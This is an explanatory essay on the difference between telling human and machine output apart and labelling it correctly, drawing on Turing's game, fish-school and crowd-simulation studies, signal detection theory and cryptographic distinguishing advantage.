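# Telling machine output apart and saying which it is: what human realism ratings can certify

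## What is the difference between telling two things apart and saying which is which?

Researchers who build machines that imitate people or other living things often ask human observers to judge the result. Viewers rate how real a computer-generated face looks, players in a chat game decide whether they are talking to a person, and students watch a simulated crowd beside the recorded movements of a real one. The practice goes back at least to 1950, when the mathematician Alan Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a conversation game, now usually called the Turing test. These studies often lead to the claim that people cannot tell machine output from human output. That claim can mean two different things, and the same data may support one and refute the other.

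Suppose an observer watches six pairs of short clips. In each pair, one clip shows the movements of a real group and the other shows a computer simulation, with left and right assigned at random. The observer is asked to pick the real clip but picks the simulation all six times, for a score of zero. The observer has still separated the real clips from the simulated ones exactly as someone with a perfect score would have, but has swapped the labels. Webster and Amos (2019), in *A Turing Test for Crowds*, used six such pairs showing moving pedestrians and counted scores of zero and six alike as a correct partition of the clips.

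Luck could occasionally produce such a score. Someone tossing a coin has a 1/64 chance of getting all six pairs wrong and the same chance of getting all six right, so about one guesser in 32 sorts the clips perfectly by accident. A single observer's score of zero is therefore only weak evidence that the observer can tell the clips apart, but the evidence is strong if far more than one in 32 of a large group score zero or six.

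*Distinguishing* means responding differently to human and machine items, whether or not the labels given are right. *Identifying* means saying correctly which item is human ("real" in the toy case) and which is machine-made. Nobody can identify reliably without distinguishing, since a person who responds to both kinds alike can only be right by luck. The observer with the score of zero shows that a person can distinguish without identifying.

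A single trial cannot separate the two abilities. A wrong pick may be a guess or a confident misreading, and only the pattern over many trials can distinguish them. Averaging across observers can hide that pattern. If one observer gets none of six pairs right and another gets all six, their mean is three, the same as expected from guessing, even though both told every pair apart.

People who study the senses have long tested the two abilities separately. In *Human pairs show collective benefit in olfactory perception*, participants took a discrimination test, in which they smelled three pens and had to find the one with a different odour, and an identification test, in which they matched the smell of a single pen to one of four words. Speech researchers make the same distinction. *Examining the Relationship Between Speech Perception, Production Distinctness, and Production Variability* describes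 an identification task, in which a listener labels a sound, and a discrimination task, in which a listener hears two sounds and answers "same" or "different". Listeners can hear a difference between two vowels and still give both the same label. The toy case is stranger because the observer uses two labels consistently but has them reversed.

Writing about AI output often uses these terms more loosely. *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025) has "identify" in its title but concludes that people "struggle to distinguish" real images from generated ones. In *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, participants, some of them exceptionally good at recognising faces, saw a real and a synthetic face side by side and had to indicate which was "not real". The paper classes this as a discrimination task, but a participant who always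 saw the difference and always took the synthetic face for the photograph would score zero.

### Statistical fit, believability and indistinguishability

People often confuse three properties of machine output in the same way. The first is *statistical fit*, which is how closely the output matches real data on measured properties. For a crowd, Webster and Amos measured how closely the walkers' directions aligned, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the distance from each walker to the nearest neighbour. Herbert-Read, Romenskyy and Sumpter (2015) note in *A Turing test for collective motion* that simulated fish schools often match real ones in large-scale properties such as order and structure. An analyst can compute fit without an observer, but the result covers only the properties the analyst chose to measure.

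*Believability* is how plausible an output seems to an observer, so it depends on what that observer expects. *Indistinguishability* means that an observer's responses to the two kinds of item don't differ. It depends on the observer and the conditions, since an expert with an hour may find a difference that a passer-by with ten seconds would miss.

Coin tosses show that matching the real thing on one measure, being indistinguishable from it, and seeming plausible are three different properties. A program that endlessly alternates heads and tails produces exactly the right share of heads, but anybody can tell its output from real tosses. A program with a good random number generator matches real tosses on every measure, and nobody can tell its output from theirs, but it may still seem implausible. Many people think that chance avoids long runs, and they will call six heads in a row a fake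 whether the run came from the program or from a coin. If a programmer wrote a generator that breaks up long runs, these people would rate its output higher than real tosses, so their ratings would separate the two.

A rating of machine output, whether low or high, means little until one knows how the same observer rated the real items. The purpose of the output also matters. Webster and Amos point out that an evacuation planner needs a simulation that matches how crowds behave, while a video game maker needs one that players find convincing.

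The vocabulary makes the confusion worse. In 2019, Webster and Amos used "realism" to mean statistical fit, and noted that "believability" is often used as a synonym for "realistic". The published version, *A Turing test for crowds* (Webster and Amos, 2020), replaced "realism" with "accuracy". But a *realism rating*, a score or yes/no verdict on how real, human or believable one item seems, measures believability and involves no comparison with data.

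### What each task asks of the observer

Researchers can choose from a few tasks, which differ in how many items the observer gets and whether the observer must already have an idea of what "human" looks like.

| Task | What the observer gets | What the observer answers | Correct by guessing | Needs an idea of "human"? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realism rating | one item | a score for how real it seems | no right answer | yes |
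| Human/machine verdict | one item | "human" or "machine" | 1/2, if both kinds are equally common | yes |
| Forced choice | one human and one machine item | which is the human one | 1/2 | yes |
| Same–different | two items of the same or different kinds | "same" or "different" | 1/2, if half the pairs differ | no |
| Odd-one-out (triangle test) | three items, two of one kind | which is the odd one | 1/3 | no |
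| ABX | one reference of each kind, A and B, then an unknown X | whether X matches A or B | 1/2 | no |

Verdicts on single items depend partly on where the judge draws the line between categories, a weakness that food scientists know well. Wichchukit and O'Mahony (2010), in *A Transfer of Technology from Engineering*, describe a judge who tastes two very similar foods one at a time, one of them slightly rancid, and has to name each. The judge calls every sensation beyond a certain line rancid. If the line is in the wrong place, the judge may taste the difference clearly and still give the wrong name. A suspicious judge of chatbots does much the same by answering "machine" to nearly everyone. Rating scales have the same problem, since a scale with several steps requires the judge to draw several such lines.

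Forced choice largely removes the effect of an observer's suspicion or generosity, because the observer only has to compare the two items and any such bias applies equally to both. The observer still has to decide which item is human. A food taster asked to pick the more rancid sample knows what rancid tastes like, but observers asked "Which one is human?" aren't told what quality to look for. They choose their own, perhaps smooth movement or spelling mistakes. If the machine items have more of that quality, an observer will repeatedly pick the machine as the human.

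In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) draw a related contrast between two conversational tests. An interrogator with one partner has to compare that partner with a mental model of how people behave, whereas an interrogator with two partners can compare a person and a machine directly. They add that even this harder two-partner test measures how well a partner's behaviour matches the interrogator's "internal model" of humanlikeness. Seeing both partners helps the interrogator notice a difference between them but does not show which one is human.

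The last three tasks in the table are *label-free tests*: they ask only whether items differ, which is the odd one out, or which belong together. The usual model of the odd-one-out task shows why no label comes in. Greengard, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Fast likelihood evaluation for multivariate sensory discrimination models*, assume that each item leaves a somewhat noisy impression on the observer, who finds the two impressions that lie closest together and names the remaining item as the odd one. Write x₁ and x₂ for the impressions from the two items of one kind, y for the impression from the third, and ρ for the distance between any two impressions. The observer is right when

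ρ(x₁, x₂) < min{ρ(x₁, y), ρ(x₂, y)}.

The words "human" and "machine" do not occur in this rule, so an observer who has them reversed does as well as one who has them right.

Same–different tasks are easy to explain to participants, but the answers are harder to interpret. Wichchukit and O'Mahony compare the observer's standard to a yardstick. The observer calls two items "different" only if they seem further apart than the yardstick's length, so someone with a long yardstick will say "same" about pairs that they sense to be slightly unlike. Observers may also follow different procedures. *Deciphering human decision rules in motion discrimination* describes one in which the observer first assigns each item to a category and then checks whether the categories match. Even with this procedure, someone who reverses the labels, calling the human item "machine" and the machine item "human", still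 correctly answers "different".

Two scientists at Bell Labs described the ABX test in 1950 for audio research. The observer decides which of two references, A or B, matches a third item, X. The references may or may not be labelled. If the experimenter says that A is human and B is machine-made, the observer is given knowledge they would need to have already in a forced-choice test. A correct match then shows that the observer can detect the difference and use the examples. It does not show whether they would recognise a machine-made item on its own, without examples.

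Label-free tests are harder to interpret when the items are faces or essays. A taster can get two samples from the same bottle, but photographs of different people differ in many ways unrelated to their origin. An observer looking for the odd face among three may choose the only one with a beard. Experimenters can match the items in content, or explain that two of the three have the same origin without saying which. Even then, an observer may fail only because they attended to the wrong difference.

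### Turing's game

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, began with a parlour game for a man, a woman and an interrogator. The interrogator sits in a separate room, knows the other two only as X and Y, and sends them written questions. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. The interrogator must then say which of X and Y is the man and which is the woman. Turing then let a machine take the man's part. In the version that became standard, the other player is any human, and the interrogator must say which of the two is human. This makes the game a forced choice between whole conversations. The interrogator cannot answer that both seem human, or that one seems odd for reasons they can't name.

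Turing's criterion was whether the interrogator would "decide wrongly as often" with the machine as in the game between a man and a woman. A better-known figure comes from later in the paper, where Turing predicted that by around the year 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who are you?* that this forecast was not part of the criterion.

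Many people have still read the 70 per cent figure as the pass mark. The entry on the Turing test in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science lists three ways of scoring the game: by that figure, by whether the machine does better than chance at convincing the interrogator, and by comparison with the man–woman game. It also describes a version from 1952, in which each member of a jury questions a single hidden player. Turing saw that jurors afraid of being fooled might answer "machine" every time "without proper consideration". This is the same problem as the food taster's misplaced line.

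All three ways of scoring count wrong identifications. An interrogator who named the machine as the human in every game would give it the best possible result under any of them, even though he had told the two players apart every time. Turing's paper also contains a stricter idea. Given enough storage and speed, a digital computer could mimic any machine that moves between definite states, and an interrogator faced with the two "would be unable to distinguish them", so he would have no difference to label.

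People may give machine output high realism ratings because nobody could tell it from human work, or because it fits their expectations better than human work does. Similarly, people who fail to identify machine output may be guessing, or they may see a difference and misread it. Feedback could correct a misreading but wouldn't help someone who is guessing. If the observer in the toy case were told that the labels are reversed, their next score could be six out of six.

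## What did the experiments with fish schools and crowds find?

Experiments on moving groups show especially clearly that people can tell two things apart without being able to say which is which. The experiments build on a Turing-like test for models of living things, which the computer scientist David Harel proposed in 2005. Under his test, a model of a whole organism would be complete when a team of professionals could not tell it from the real one. The judges would need a barrier between themselves and whatever they were questioning, because otherwise they could recognise the model by its lack of smell, or by how quickly it answered a question that a laboratory would need an experiment to settle. A pass would be provisional, since biologists keep learning and a later team might notice something missing. The judges would also have to know the subject well. In a passage that Webster and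 Amos quote, Harel wrote that they "can't simply be any humans of average intelligence".

Under Harel's rule, a model fails if experts can tell it apart from the original, even if they mistake the model for the original. The researchers who applied the idea to fish schools and crowds asked observers which group was real, so they also tested whether observers could identify the original.

### Fish schools

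In *A Turing test for collective motion*, James Herbert-Read and two colleagues at Uppsala University put groups of 10 to 60 Pacific blue-eyes, a small Australian fish, in a shallow round tank 76 centimetres across. They filmed the groups from above and used software to track every fish. They then built a self-propelled particle model, a simulation in which each fish is a moving point that responds to neighbours within a certain range.

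The team compared the model with the fish on the two measures that Webster and Amos later used for crowds, alignment and nearest-neighbour distance. Both teams call the first one polarization and compute it as

φ = (1/N) |Σ exp(iθⱼ)|

Here N is the number of fish and θⱼ is the heading of fish j. The formula treats each heading as an arrow of length 1, adds up the arrows and divides the length of the result by N. It gives 1 if all the fish face the same way and about 0 if they face in all directions. Small fish were less aligned and further apart than large ones, and the model reproduced this difference when the team changed only the range over which the fish respond to each other.

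An analyst can calculate both measures from a still picture, so neither shows how an individual moves from one moment to the next. They also leave out much of what is in the picture. If half a group heads east and half heads west, its polarization is 0, the same as for a group whose members face in every direction.

The team then made a game with two windows side by side. In one, ten dots followed the recorded paths of real fish, and in the other, ten dots followed paths from the model. The dots served as Harel's barrier because they hid everything except movement. Each player saw six pairs and tried to pick the real fish in each. Eighteen biologists and theoreticians who study collective motion succeeded on their first attempt. The team then put the game online and advertised it on Twitter, and 1,775 people played, counting each internet address as one person.

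If all the online players had guessed, about 55 would have scored zero or six. The paper charts the scores without giving exact counts, but both extremes were more common than guessing predicts. A chi-squared test, which compares the whole spread of scores with the spread expected from guessing, gave a value of 367.7. Guessing would produce a value above 12.6 only one time in twenty.

The paper concludes that the public could tell the schools apart but "were unsure which was which". That may be true of many players. Someone who sees a difference but doesn't know which look is real might guess at the first pair and then choose the same look every time. About half of such players would score zero and half would score six. Players with firm but opposite beliefs about fish would produce the same pattern. In either case, the average score could hide the split.

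Repeat players provide some evidence that the choices were not arbitrary. The team compared the first two games of 119 people who had played more than once. Scores rose in the second game, and chance would produce a rise that large only about twice in a thousand times. The two scores were also correlated (R = 0.24), so people who had picked the real fish, or the simulation, tended to do the same again. The correlation is weak, with first scores accounting for only about 6% of the variation in second scores, but it may understate how reliably players saw the difference. A player who went from zero to six after realising that the labels were backwards would weaken the correlation, even though that player had told every pair apart in both games.

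Public accounts of the study left out the reversed labels. R&D World's *Online Game Reveals Something Fishy about Mathematical Models* (2015) reported that experts and the public alike "could differentiate between simulated and real fish". This is correct in the sense that both groups could tell the two apart, but most readers would take it to mean that the public knew which fish were real.

The researchers also asked for comments only from players who had got all six pairs right, according to Uppsala University's *An online game reveals something fishy about mathematical models* (2015). These players often mentioned the smoothness of the paths and the way the group was arranged, and Herbert-Read hoped to use such comments to improve the model. Players who scored zero had probably noticed differences too, and could have explained why they took the simulation for real fish.

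The team suggested that such a game could help tune a model, with players moving up a level only when they correctly identified the difference. If a programmer instead kept whichever version of the model fooled the most people, players who could tell that version from real fish every time but reversed the labels would count as evidence of success.

### Crowds in a university hall

Webster and Amos used the same design with human crowds, and this time they did study the comments of people who had everything backwards. Their recordings came from a public collection of more than 299,000 walking paths. A camera 23 metres above the floor recorded the paths in 2010 in the Informatics Forum, a hall at the University of Edinburgh about 16 metres by 12, with eleven ways in and out. The walkers were going about their day, not taking part in an experiment. Webster and Amos chose six clips at random,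 each with between 104 and 194 people.

They made a simulated counterpart of every clip using the social force model in Vadere, an open-source program. The model moves walkers as if forces pulled them towards some things and pushed them away from others, such as walls and other people. Each simulated crowd had the same number of people as the real one and the same pattern of entry times and door use. Nearest-neighbour distances were also similar, and polarization differed by only about 2%, with the real crowds slightly more aligned, perhaps because groups sometimes left a lecture together.

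The team drew both crowds from above, with a filled circle for each person and an arrow for the direction they faced. The team had first tried animated human figures but found that these distracted viewers from the patterns of movement.

In the first trial, 384 undergraduates, most of them studying computer science, watched the six pairs and marked which crowd in each pair they thought was real. They averaged 1.6 out of 6, whereas a group this large would nearly always average between 2.9 and 3.1 by guessing. The most common score was zero, with 140 students (36.46%) choosing the wrong crowd in every pair. Another 14 (3.65%) got all six right. These 154 students all separated the real crowds from the others in every pair, even though most of them mislabelled which was which. Guessing would produce about 12 such students.

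Most of the other students also tended to pick the wrong crowd. The 230 with scores from one to five averaged roughly 2.3, and even the best of the nine classes averaged 2.46. But the students differed in how they responded. If each had had the same 27% chance of picking the real crowd in every pair, about 60 would have scored zero and probably nobody would have scored six. The actual figures of 140 and 14 suggest that many students were consistently wrong and a few consistently right, while others were less certain or saw no difference.

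In the second trial, 156 master's students in engineering saw the same twelve clips one at a time and called each one "Real" or "Simulated". They averaged 4.47 correct out of 12, below the 6 expected from guessing. A bias toward either answer cannot explain this, because half the clips were real and someone who gave the same answer every time would have got 6 right.

With single clips, the students did much worse than random guessers would. The paper's abstract says that their performance was "not enough to out-perform random guessing", which is true but could suggest that they were guessing. Most of those who sorted the clips perfectly had a definite but wrong idea of what a real crowd looks like. If they had simply not known which crowd was which, they would have chosen their labels arbitrarily, and about as many would have scored six as zero. In the first trial, zeros outnumbered sixes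 by ten to one. Webster and Amos call their result "a much stronger version" of the one with fish, but the pattern is also different, because the fish players were split between right and wrong while the students were mostly wrong.

Anyone who counted only the correct answers might conclude that the simulation had passed the test. The same problem arises with chatbots that judges often pick as the human.

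Webster and Amos conclude that seeing the crowds side by side makes the task harder, because 37% of answers were correct with single clips and only 27% with pairs. But pairs may have made the crowds easier to tell apart and still lowered the score, because people who have the labels reversed give more wrong answers when they see the difference more clearly. The two trials used different students, so the scores can't show which explanation is right. Webster and Amos recommend single clips for future tests with experts, which would make the experts' task harder if pairs do make differences easier to see.

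### What the students expected of a crowd

After the pairs trial, the students could write down what had helped them recognise the real crowd. Webster and Amos focused on the answers of those who had scored zero. The most common theme was rapid or random movement, which 72 participants took for a fault in the simulation. "Fast change suggests fake", one wrote. But the sudden changes were in the recordings of real people. Another 22 participants thought that real people would avoid each other and that figures who overlapped or collided must be simulated. But the real walkers often came close together, while the social force model keeps simulated walkers apart where possible. Seven believed that real people know where they are going and "don't really stand around", although the only groups that stood still were real.

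These students expected a crowd to be smooth, purposeful and well spaced, which describes the simulation fairly well. Webster and Amos speculate that computing students may have learned this picture from video games with simple crowd models.

The two measures that Webster and Amos had matched could not capture sudden turns and pauses, because these happen over time. The fish players with perfect scores had also mentioned how smooth the paths were. In both studies, people seem to have noticed a kind of difference the researchers' statistics left out.

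In their 2019 preprint, Webster and Amos concluded more bluntly that, for lay people, "realistic crowds are not believable (and vice versa)". They left this sentence out of the published version. The claim holds only if "realistic" means "real", but the preprint uses the word for statistical fit. In that sense their simulation was realistic, because it matched the data on both of the chosen measures, and most of the students believed it was real.

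In the preprint, Webster and Amos also challenged other researchers who had argued that simulated crowds lose credibility when nobody in them talks, looks around or scratches their head. They replied that this argument had little evidence, since nobody had rigorously tested whether adding these details made a crowd more plausible to viewers. Their own results suggest that some lifelike details could make a crowd less plausible.

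### Differences that came from the recording

Some of what the students noticed may have come from the camera tracking. The software worked from nine images a second and sometimes misjudged a person's direction, which made the arrow on screen flick rapidly between two headings. Students who wrote that the fake crowd "changed direction too quickly" may have been describing these errors. If so, they had noticed something artificial but were wrong about its source.

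Webster and Amos knew about the flicking and added similar noise to the simulation. At each time step, a simulated walker's arrow had a 15% chance of jumping by up to 45 degrees. They had no reliable way to measure the noise in the recordings, so they adjusted the simulated noise by eye until the two looked alike. Matching by eye could easily have left a difference in how often or how sharply the arrows flicked, and it relied on the same kind of human judgement that the experiment was testing. They say that the added noise had no effect on how people perceived the simulated crowds, but they did not report showing anyone a version without it.

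The simulation matched the recordings in alignment and spacing but not in speed. In 20 clips that the team used to calibrate the simulation, real people walked at an average of 1.17 metres a second and simulated ones at 1.63, because little got in the simulated walkers' way. The team adjusted the playback speed to bring walking speeds closer to normal, which may have narrowed the gap on screen. They argue that the difference did not affect the students, because the students complained of rapid movement in the real clips, where people were slower. But a faster and steadier flow could still have helped students tell the clips apart, even if none of them described it as speed.

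The finding that people told the clips apart and gave them the wrong labels still holds, but these problems make the explanation less certain. If the flicking arrows caused the result, the students may have had a reasonable idea of how people walk but not known what tracking errors look like.

The choice of clips limits the findings too. The two trials had 540 participants in total, enough to show quite precisely how students respond to these clips. But everyone judged the same six recordings from one hall, each paired with a single simulation, and other crowds might give other results. The six pairs also shared the same clues, so a student who decided that jerky movement meant "fake" could get all six wrong because of that one belief. A score of zero should therefore not count as six separate mistakes.

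Separate work suggests that the effect extends beyond these clips. *Assessing the perceived realism of agent crowd behaviour within virtual urban environments* (O'Connor, 2016) reports doctoral research at Coventry University that used psychophysics, the study of how physical differences relate to what people perceive. The research found that people do not always see recorded crowd behaviour as more real than a simulation, and that closer copies of recorded behaviour did not always seem more plausible.

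### Showing people real crowds first

In *Crowd-Sourced Identification of Characteristics of Collective Human Motion*, Amos and Webster (2022) tested whether people would label the clips correctly once they had seen what real crowds look like. They moved the single-clip test online and recruited 232 people through social media. The six real clips had the same numbers of people as those in the earlier study, so they were apparently the same recordings. This time the program drew a person's arrow only while that person was moving, which removed the flicking arrows of people who stood still.

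Untrained viewers still got only about 30% of the clips right. Flicking arrows on stationary people therefore can't be the main cause of the reversed labels, although errors in tracking moving people may have contributed. The low scores also show that the reversal was not limited to students in a classroom.

Some months later, 50 of the 232 took a second test in return for a £10 gift card. They first watched six clips that the researchers told them were real, then classified 18 new ones: six recordings, six simulations from the social force model and six from another movement model. Their average score rose from 27% on the first test to 60.22%.

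The trained group did somewhat better than chance on both real and simulated clips. Participants correctly identified 63% of the new clips from the social force model and 59% of those from the other model. Given their overall score, they must also have identified roughly 59% of the real ones. That overall score was still lower than the 67% someone would have got by answering "simulated" every time, since only a third of the new clips were real.

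The improvement does not show that they had become better at seeing the difference, because these 50 people would have scored 73% on the first test if they had reversed every answer. Viewers can learn from a few labelled examples which name belongs to a difference they already see. They may have scored only 60% because the new clips were harder, or because only some people switched their labels. Individual scores varied widely, and some people did worse than before.

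The examples may not even have caused the improvement. At the end of the first test, the website told participants how many of the real crowds they had identified. Anyone told they had identified none could work out that their labels were probably backwards and switch them next time without seeing any examples. The fish players had also improved on their second game, with no training. Amos and Webster had no comparison group that took the second test untrained, so their data can't separate the effect of the examples from that of practice or of knowing the first score. They waited four months so that nothing learned in the first test would carry over, but people may well remember a surprising score for that long.

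Amos and Webster regard the 50 people who returned as representative of all 232, because their first-test scores did not differ significantly from the scores of those who did not return (27% against 31%, p = 0.07). This is weak evidence that the two groups were alike, given their size. The 50 had also chosen to leave an email address and accept the invitation, so they may have been more interested than the others.

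The comments after training were nearly the opposite of what the untrained students had written. About 21% of the points people made were that real crowds move unpredictably, and 16% were that simulated ones move smoothly. Participants who mentioned either had improved on their first score by around 400% on average. This is less impressive than it sounds, because someone who got one clip in twelve right on the first test and guessed half of them right on the second would have improved by 500%. The comments associated with falling scores repeated the old misconceptions, that simulated crowds change speed or direction suddenly and that real people avoid collisions.

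Amos and Webster recommend that programmers make simulated walkers less predictable and let them pass closer to one another. They expect these changes to make simulations more believable, but had not yet tested them. The changes should bring a simulation closer to the recordings, but untrained people took these same features as signs of a fake, so they might find the improved simulation less believable than the old one. Amos and Webster recognise part of this problem, saying that greater realism may be valuable only if the users of a simulation can recognise it. They suggest showing real crowds to decision-makers first, as they did with their participants.

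Researchers still ask viewers which crowd looks more realistic. In a user study for *Attribute-Aware Crowd Generation* (2026), 50 participants recruited online compared crowds from a new system with crowds from an existing one, CrowdES, and most responses favoured the new system. Both crowds in each comparison were simulated. If these viewers shared the Northumbria students' idea of a crowd, they could have chosen the smoother simulation even if the other was closer to how people really move.

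## How can one separate an observer's sensitivity from the observer's labels?

The percentage of correct answers depends on how different the two kinds of item seem to the observer, how readily the observer says "human", and whether the observer has the labels the right way round. Psychologists separate these with signal detection theory, which they developed in the 1950s. Its central idea dates from 1860, when Gustav Fechner proposed that random variation in the nervous system makes the same weight feel slightly heavier on some occasions than on others. If so, someone who misjudges two similar weights is not guessing, because the lighter one felt heavier that time.

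### An internal scale and a dividing line

Suppose every item gives the observer an impression somewhere on a line from "machine-like" to "human-like". Impressions vary among human items and among machine items. In the simplest version of the theory, the impressions from each kind follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), and the two curves have the same spread. Sensitivity, or d′, is the mean of the human curve minus the mean of the machine curve, in standard deviations. At a d′ of 0 the curves coincide, at 1 they still overlap heavily, and at 4 they hardly overlap.

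An observer who judges one item at a time needs a dividing line, or criterion, and answers "human" to every impression above it. Nobody else can see the impressions or the line, but an experimenter can work back to them from two frequencies. Let H be the share of human items that the observer calls human, and F the share of machine items that the observer calls human. Write Φ(x) for the proportion of a bell curve that lies below a point x standard deviations above its centre, and z for the reverse operation, so that Φ(1) = 0.84 and z(0.84) = 1. If the machine curve has its centre at 0 and the dividing line is at c, then

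H = Φ(d′ − c) and F = Φ(−c).

Taking z of both and subtracting removes c:

d′ = z(H) − z(F).

In *Thurstonian scaling for sensory discrimination methods*, the food statisticians Bi and Kuesten describe a taster who says "A" to 90 of 100 samples of A and to 61 of 100 samples of another kind. The z-scores for these rates are 1.28 and 0.28, and d′ is their difference, 1.00. A trusting judge who said "human" to humans and chatbots at these rates would be right 64.5% of the time. A judge who had the same d′, and so was no better at telling the two apart, but who set the cutoff midway between the two distributions would be right 69% of the time.

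Another judge might say "human" to 31% of the people and 69% of the machines. The z-scores are then −0.5 and 0.5, so d′ is −1. The two curves are as far apart for this judge as for the one who is right 69% of the time, but they are in the opposite order. The size of d′ therefore measures how well a judge tells people from machines, and its sign shows whether the labels are right. A small negative d′ may be due to chance, because the scores of judges who see no difference fall on both sides of zero.

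### The crowd scores on this scale

A forced choice involves no dividing line, only a comparison of two impressions. On average the human item's impression lies d′ above the machine item's, and the difference between them has a standard deviation of √2, because the variances of the two impressions add up. The observer is right whenever this difference is above zero, so

proportion correct = Φ(d′/√2).

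The undergraduates who watched real and simulated crowds side by side averaged 1.6 correct out of 6, or 26.7%. The z-score for a proportion of 0.267 is −0.62, and multiplying by √2 gives a d′ of about −0.88. A group that saw the difference equally well and applied the labels correctly would have scored 73.3%.

The same scale helps test Webster and Amos's conclusion that showing pairs made the task harder. Students were right 37% of the time with single clips and 27% with pairs. For single items, with the dividing line midway, the proportion correct is Φ(d′/2), so 37% corresponds to a d′ of about −0.65. Observers with that sensitivity would score about 32% on pairs. In theory, the change of task alone therefore accounts for roughly half of the drop, with no change in what the students could see. The rest suggests that the difference was clearer in the pairs, though the two trials used different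 students. If the students who saw single clips leaned towards one answer, their true d′ was further from zero than −0.65, and the change of task accounts for more of the drop.

### The distinguishing advantage

Cryptographers had to define "indistinguishable" precisely, because they want to prove that an encrypted message looks like random noise to anyone without the key. Their observer is an algorithm, called a distinguisher, that receives a sample from one of two sources and outputs 0 or 1. Karpman (2023), in *A short introduction to provable security in symmetric cryptography*, defines its advantage as the absolute difference between how often it outputs 1 for one source and how often it does so for the other. With H and F as before,

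advantage = |H − F|.

A distinguisher that is always wrong has H = 0 and F = 1. Its advantage is 1, the same as that of a distinguisher that is always right, because reversing its output would make it always right. Unlike d′, the advantage depends on where an observer draws the dividing line. The trusting judge with rates of 90% and 61% has an advantage of 0.29, and the judge with rates of 31% and 69% has an advantage of 0.38, although d′ has the same size for both.

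The advantage describes one observer. To describe the items themselves, mathematicians use the total variation distance. Write P(x) for the probability that a human source produces item x, and Q(x) for the probability that the machine does. Then

total variation distance = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|,

where the sum runs over every possible item. It is 0 if the two sources are identical and 1 if they never produce the same item.

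Suppose 20% of real crowd clips look smooth, 30% mixed and 50% jerky, and 60% of simulated clips look smooth, 30% mixed and 10% jerky. The distance is ½(0.4 + 0 + 0.4) = 0.4. An observer who calls only the jerky clips real gives that label to 50% of the real clips and 10% of the simulated ones, for an advantage of 0.4. An observer who calls only the smooth clips real gives that label to 20% of the real clips and 60% of the simulated ones, so the advantage is also 0.4. An observer who judges by something unrelated to the source, such as whether the first walker enters from the left, has an advantage of 0.

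Karpman proves that an observer's advantage in telling human from machine output cannot exceed the total variation distance. Labeling an item "human" raises the advantage if people produce that item more often than the machine does, and lowers it otherwise. The best possible observer therefore says "human" to exactly the items that people produce more often, which gives an advantage equal to the total variation distance. An observer who reverses every label has the same advantage.

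Any observer's advantage, apart from sampling error, is therefore a lower bound on the real difference between the two sources. If a group of students reaches 0.3, the distance is at least 0.3. But an advantage of 0 puts no upper limit on the distance. Suppose a program sets the last binary digit of every pixel's brightness to zero. No viewer can see so small a change, but a short script that reads those digits could separate the program's images from ordinary photographs almost without error. Human judges would then have an advantage of 0 even though the distance was close to 1. The best distinguisher also needs complete knowledge of both sources, which, as Karpman notes, cryptographers seldom have. Nobody has it for human writing or human faces.

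An observer's impressions of human and machine items can differ even when d′ is zero. Suppose that the human and machine curves have the same centre but the machine curve is half as wide, because the machine produces only typical examples. An observer who is shown one item of each kind and asked "Which seems more human?" will be right half the time. But an observer who calls items near the centre "machine" and items far from it in either direction "human" would have an advantage of about 0.32.

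How the observer gathers evidence also matters. Karpman gives an example that can be put in terms of three yes/no questions, of which an interrogator may ask two. One source answers at random. The other always follows one of four patterns, chosen with equal probability: no–no–yes, no–yes–yes, yes–yes–no or yes–yes–yes. If the interrogator picks both questions beforehand, the advantage can't exceed 1/4. But an interrogator can instead ask the first question, then follow a "no" with the third question or a "yes" with the second. The patterned source always answers "yes" to this follow-up, while the random source does so only half the time, so the advantage is 1/2. A Turing test with a fixed list of questions could therefore miss a difference that an interrogator would find by choosing questions based on earlier answers.

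Observers can also do better with more items. *Characterizing the Distinguishability of Product Distributions through Multicalibration* (2024) explains that if one item allows an advantage of at most ε, then k independent items from the same source allow at most kε. The advantage often grows more slowly than this, and in some cases an observer needs on the order of 1/ε² items before it becomes large, or roughly 10,000 items when ε is 0.01. People who fail on single items may therefore be missing a small difference that a large collection would reveal.

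An observer with a large advantage but reversed labels needs only a few labelled examples to correct them. Brakerski and Goldreich, in *From Absolute Distinguishability to Positive Distinguishability*, worked out how much one labelled example of each kind helps. Suppose a distinguisher answers "human" for human items with probability p and for machine items with probability q, and nobody knows which is larger. Before it judges a new item, a tester gives it one item known to be human and one known to be machine-made. If it labels both correctly, the tester keeps its answer about the new item. If it labels both incorrectly, the tester reverses that answer. If it gives both the same label, the tester replaces the answer with a coin toss.

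The probability of keeping the answer minus the probability of reversing it is p(1 − q) − q(1 − p), which equals p − q. Multiplying this by the original difference, also p − q, gives a new difference of (p − q)², which is never negative, whatever the original labels were. If p is 0.3 and q is 0.7, the original difference is −0.4. The new difference is +0.16 with one example of each kind, about 0.23 with two, and approaches 0.4 with many. If an observer is always wrong, one example of each kind makes every later answer right.

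### Groups that disagree about the labels

So far d′ and the advantage have described a single observer. Most studies report an average over many observers, where results with opposite signs can cancel out. If half the observers in a six-pair test get every pair right and the other half get every pair wrong, their mean score is 3, which is what guessing would produce on average, and a d′ computed from the pooled answers is 0. Average accuracy can therefore be 50% even when everyone in the group distinguishes the items perfectly.

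The spread of the scores reveals what the mean conceals. Each score in the split group lies 3 away from the mean, so the variance is 9. Six coin tosses have a variance of 6 × ½ × ½ = 1.5. More generally, suppose that every observer sorts a pair consistently with probability q, and that half of them have the labels reversed. With n pairs each, the variance is

nq(1 − q) + n²(q − ½)².

The first term comes from luck and the second from the disagreement about labels. For six pairs and a q of 0.8, the variance is 4.2, which is easy to distinguish from the 1.5 that guessing alone would give. For a q of 0.6 it is 1.8, and a researcher would need many observers to detect the difference. If each observer judges only one pair, the variance is ¼ for every value of q, so researchers cannot tell a split group from a group of guessers, however many people take part.

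The undergraduates also disagreed with one another, though they did not split evenly. Their scores had a variance of at least 1.9, but the variance would have been about 1.2 if every student had the same 26.7% chance of picking the real crowd. The pooled d′ of −0.88 is therefore an average over students whose d′ values differed, a few of them positive, and a typical student's d′ was probably larger in magnitude.

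Pooling also makes the results of Amos and Webster's training experiment ambiguous. The 50 people who returned had a d′ of about −1.2 on their first test, assuming they had no bias towards either answer. After training, it was roughly +0.6 for clips from the original simulation. Training may have reversed the labels and halved the sensitivity, but the same figures would arise if most people had switched labels, some had not, and no one had become less sensitive.

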